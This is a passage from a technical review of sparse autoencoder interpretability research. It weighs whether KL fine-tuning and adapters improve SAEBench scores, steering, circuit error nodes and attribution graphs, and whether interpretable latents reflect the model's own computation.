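The tests use the activation at the SAE's layer and nothing after it, so the adapters in later layers, which help close the loss gap, can't affect the scores. Any change in the scores must come from the adapters before the SAE, which alter its input. The Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Chen and colleagues adapted using only later-layer adapters, would therefore score the same before and after.

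Chen and colleagues published the scores without error bars, but Chanin's reruns give an idea of the noise. Chanin ran each test five times on an unchanged SAE and multiplied the standard deviation by 3.93, which gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is significant at the 95% level. The last column below applies this formula to two Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer, one with 16,000 latents and one with 65,000:

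| Score | Before adapting | After adapting | Change | Smallest reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.732 | 0.760 | +0.028 | 0.016 to 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents off | 0.128 | 0.184 | +0.056 | 0.083 to 0.098 |
| TPP, 500 latents off | 0.372 | 0.412 | +0.040 | 0.024 to 0.039 |
| SCR, 10 latents off | 0.253 | 0.260 | +0.007 | 0.031 to 0.035 |
| SCR, 100 latents off | 0.400 | 0.526 | +0.126 | 0.063 to 0.083 |
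| Automated interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 | −0.002 | 0.012 to 0.016 |

Whether the gain in sparse probing exceeds noise depends on which SAE is used to estimate the noise. The gain also nearly disappears when the classifier can use two latents (0.832 before adapting and 0.833 after). TPP rose at all seven settings that Chen and colleagues tried. This is the best evidence of a real improvement in the table, but the settings share the same data and classifiers, so they aren't seven independent confirmations. Absorption worsened slightly, from 0.205 to 0.210.

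Chen and colleagues report that the maximum SCR score rises from 0.448 to 0.526, but the first figure comes from switching off 50 latents and the second from switching off 100. At 50 latents the two models score about the same, 0.448 and 0.447. The gain at 100 latents exceeds the noise and accounts for 72% of the improvement in the average over settings. But Chanin found a slightly negative correlation between SCR and the true quality of a dictionary at 100 latents, so it is hard to know what a higher score means there.

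These thresholds account only for noise in running the tests, not for the added variation from retraining the adapters with another seed or using another SAE. On this evidence, adaptation didn't damage this one SAE's latents and may have improved them a little.

#### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a direction in its activations. Chen and colleagues devised their own test, because SAEBench as they used it didn't measure effects on next-token prediction. They took a latent's direction $v$ and changed the activation $x$ to

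$$x + \alpha\,(x\cdot v)\,v.$$

If $v$ has length one, this multiplies the component of $x$ along $v$ by $1+\alpha$. Good steering should make texts about the latent's topic more likely and leave other texts alone. The researchers chose four latents, had GPT-4o mini write short texts on which each would fire, and collected unrelated texts such as recipes and Arabic tweets. They tuned $\alpha$ separately for the original and adapted models, and rescaled the log-likelihoods so that the values before steering ran from 0 to 100. These are the differences in the effect of steering between the adapted and original models, with 90% confidence intervals:

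| Latent | Texts on the topic | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 2.50 (1.94 to 3.06) | 0.20 (−0.20 to 0.60) |
| San Francisco | 0.97 (0.21 to 1.73) | 0.06 (−0.14 to 0.26) |
| Machine learning | 0.86 (0.04 to 1.68) | −0.84 (−1.27 to −0.41) |
| Covid-19 | 0.44 (0.19 to 0.69) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) |

Steering worked better in the adapted model for all four topics, with no clear increase in side effects. The improvements are small on a 100-point scale, and at the more usual 95% level the interval for machine learning would include zero. The intervals cover only the variation between texts, not the effect of choosing four recognisable topics from more than 18,000 latents or the randomness in the single adapter training run.

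The adapters in the later layers can affect steering, which works through those layers, but not the SAEBench scores above. If those layers now respond more strongly to the Trump direction, that helps with steering, but the adapted model would exaggerate how much the direction matters in the original Gemma 2. Because $\alpha$ was tuned separately, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from a stronger response and how much from a larger $\alpha$.

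### Circuit analysis and error nodes

Both repair papers name circuit analysis as the use that should benefit most, but neither tested it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues traced behaviours such as subject-verb agreement through the latents of many SAEs. Because the reconstructions are imperfect, they included each SAE's error in the circuit as an "error node". According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), about 100 latents in Pythia-70M explained most of the behaviour on these tasks, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. However, removing the error nodes on the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the circuit's interpretable latents still depended on errors that nobody could interpret.

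The arithmetic of an error node is simple. Let $m$ be the quantity under study, such as the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one, and let $\nabla m$ be its gradient with respect to the activation. The activation is the decoder bias plus the latents' contributions plus the error $x-\hat{x}$, so

$$\nabla m\cdot x = \nabla m\cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,(\nabla m\cdot d_i) + \nabla m\cdot(x-\hat{x}),$$

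where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The last term is the first-order estimate of the error node's effect. Whatever a repair removes from it moves to the latents or the bias, where a researcher can read it.

Suppose the total is 4, with 2.5 from latents and 1.5 from the error. If fine-tuning closes 40% of the loss gap, and KL grows with the square of the error, the error's effects shrink by about 23%. The error node falls from 1.5 to about 1.16, or from 38% of the total to 29%. This would be an improvement, but the node would still be one of the largest in the circuit. The estimate also assumes that the error shrinks as much in the direction relevant to verbs as on average. KL training on general text doesn't guarantee this, as the name task in the previous section showed for a different method.

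Adapters placed after the SAE don't change the reconstruction error $x-\hat{x}$, so they can't shrink the error node in a circuit. They would help only a researcher who left that node out and accepted a circuit of the adapted model instead of the original.

#### Evidence from attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a newer kind of circuit, usually built from transcoders, that shows how the latents active on one prompt influence each other and the output. Its replacement score is roughly the share of influence from input to output that passes through latents rather than error nodes. Its completeness score is a similar measure applied to each node's immediate inputs. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building these graphs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. It uses cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can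 write to the outputs of several later MLPs. Error nodes carry the remaining fifth of the influence, so a KL phase could still help somewhat. According to a figure Karvonen cites, early models of this type, with transcoders in place of the MLPs, reproduced the original model's output in only about half of cases.

No one appears to have published replacement scores for the same dictionary before and after KL fine-tuning. The closest evidence is in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Pruned neurons with a trained correction had lower KL than transcoders, but attribution graphs built from pruned neurons had lower replacement scores than those built from the Gemma Scope transcoders, at 10 to 100 active latents per token. This comparison is indirect, since the low KL depended on the correction matrix and the graphs use the neurons' own activations as nodes. The result also doesn't hold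 against TopK transcoders. But Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, and they show that reconstruction and KL don't always improve together. A method that targets KL might therefore reduce the loss gap but barely change the replacement score.

Neither kind of repair addresses the error that ordinary attribution graphs make by assuming that the same latents stay active after an intervention. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, switched off single latents in public TopK SAEs, and in 74 to 89% of cases this changed which latents fired in the SAE one layer later. On one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, an ordinary graph's median error in predicting the latents' new values was 74% of the size of the true change. Li reduced this to 12% by adding the predicted changes to every latent's score and then choosing the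 top $k$ again.

The more accurate values were worse at predicting the model's output on subject-verb agreement. Latents that enter or leave the top $k$ jump between zero and a sizeable value, and when Li decoded these jumps into an activation, the result was larger than the change the model made. The KL fine-tuning loss has no term that would discourage latents from jumping in response to interventions, because it is computed only on unaltered passages.

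### Tidy concepts and the model's own features

Karvonen argues that SAEBench favours features that are cleanly separated and easy for people to interpret, while the features a model computes with could be more entangled. If so, an end-to-end SAE might score lower because it is more faithful to the model.

RAVEL could give a less faithful dictionary a higher score. If a model stored a city's country and language along a single direction, because the two nearly always go together, a faithful dictionary would have one latent for both. Editing that latent to change the country would also change the language, which RAVEL would count as a failure. A dictionary with two separate latents would score higher, even though the model doesn't separate country from language.

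There is some evidence that latents can be interpretable without reflecting the model's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski split transcoder latents into those that closely match a single MLP neuron and the rest. The rest represented many interpretable concepts that individual neurons didn't, but they varied more between training runs and didn't match the MLP's derivative, which describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. A test based on human concepts would still score these latents well despite the mismatch.

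Probing scores can be high even when no latent represents the concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, and classifiers using neurons reached an average AUC of 0.988, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly, the transcoder latent fired on the right phrase for 75.6% of phrases, while the neuron did so for almost none. Chanin found that an SAE with random weights, tuned to the same L0, scored 0.74 on sparse probing, against 0.86 for the trained one. McDougall and colleagues note in their evaluation of Gemma Scope 2 that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality.

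If Karvonen's argument is right, a change in SAEBench scores after KL fine-tuning is no reason to choose or reject the fine-tuned dictionary. The choice would depend on the task. Someone labelling documents or building classifiers might keep the reconstruction-trained dictionary, while someone explaining a model's predictions might use the fine-tuned one. Since fine-tuning starts from the original dictionary, a lab could release both with the same latent numbering.

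However, the argument that features are faithful but hard to read could excuse almost any bad score. If end-to-end SAEs found the features a model really uses, we would expect SAEs trained with different seeds to find roughly the same ones, but the KL-only SAEs of Braun and colleagues did not. RAVEL scores are also harder to dismiss than probing scores, because RAVEL tests whether an edit changes the model's own answers.

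A better test would measure what the latents do in the unmodified model. On a task with a known mechanism, such as choosing between two names, one could subtract each active latent's contribution $f_i d_i$ from the original activation, one at a time, with no splicing or adapters. Doing this with the dictionaries from before and after KL fine-tuning would show how many latents each needs to account for the model's preference for the right name. If KL fine-tuning brings out features that the model uses, the fine-tuned dictionary should need fewer latents.
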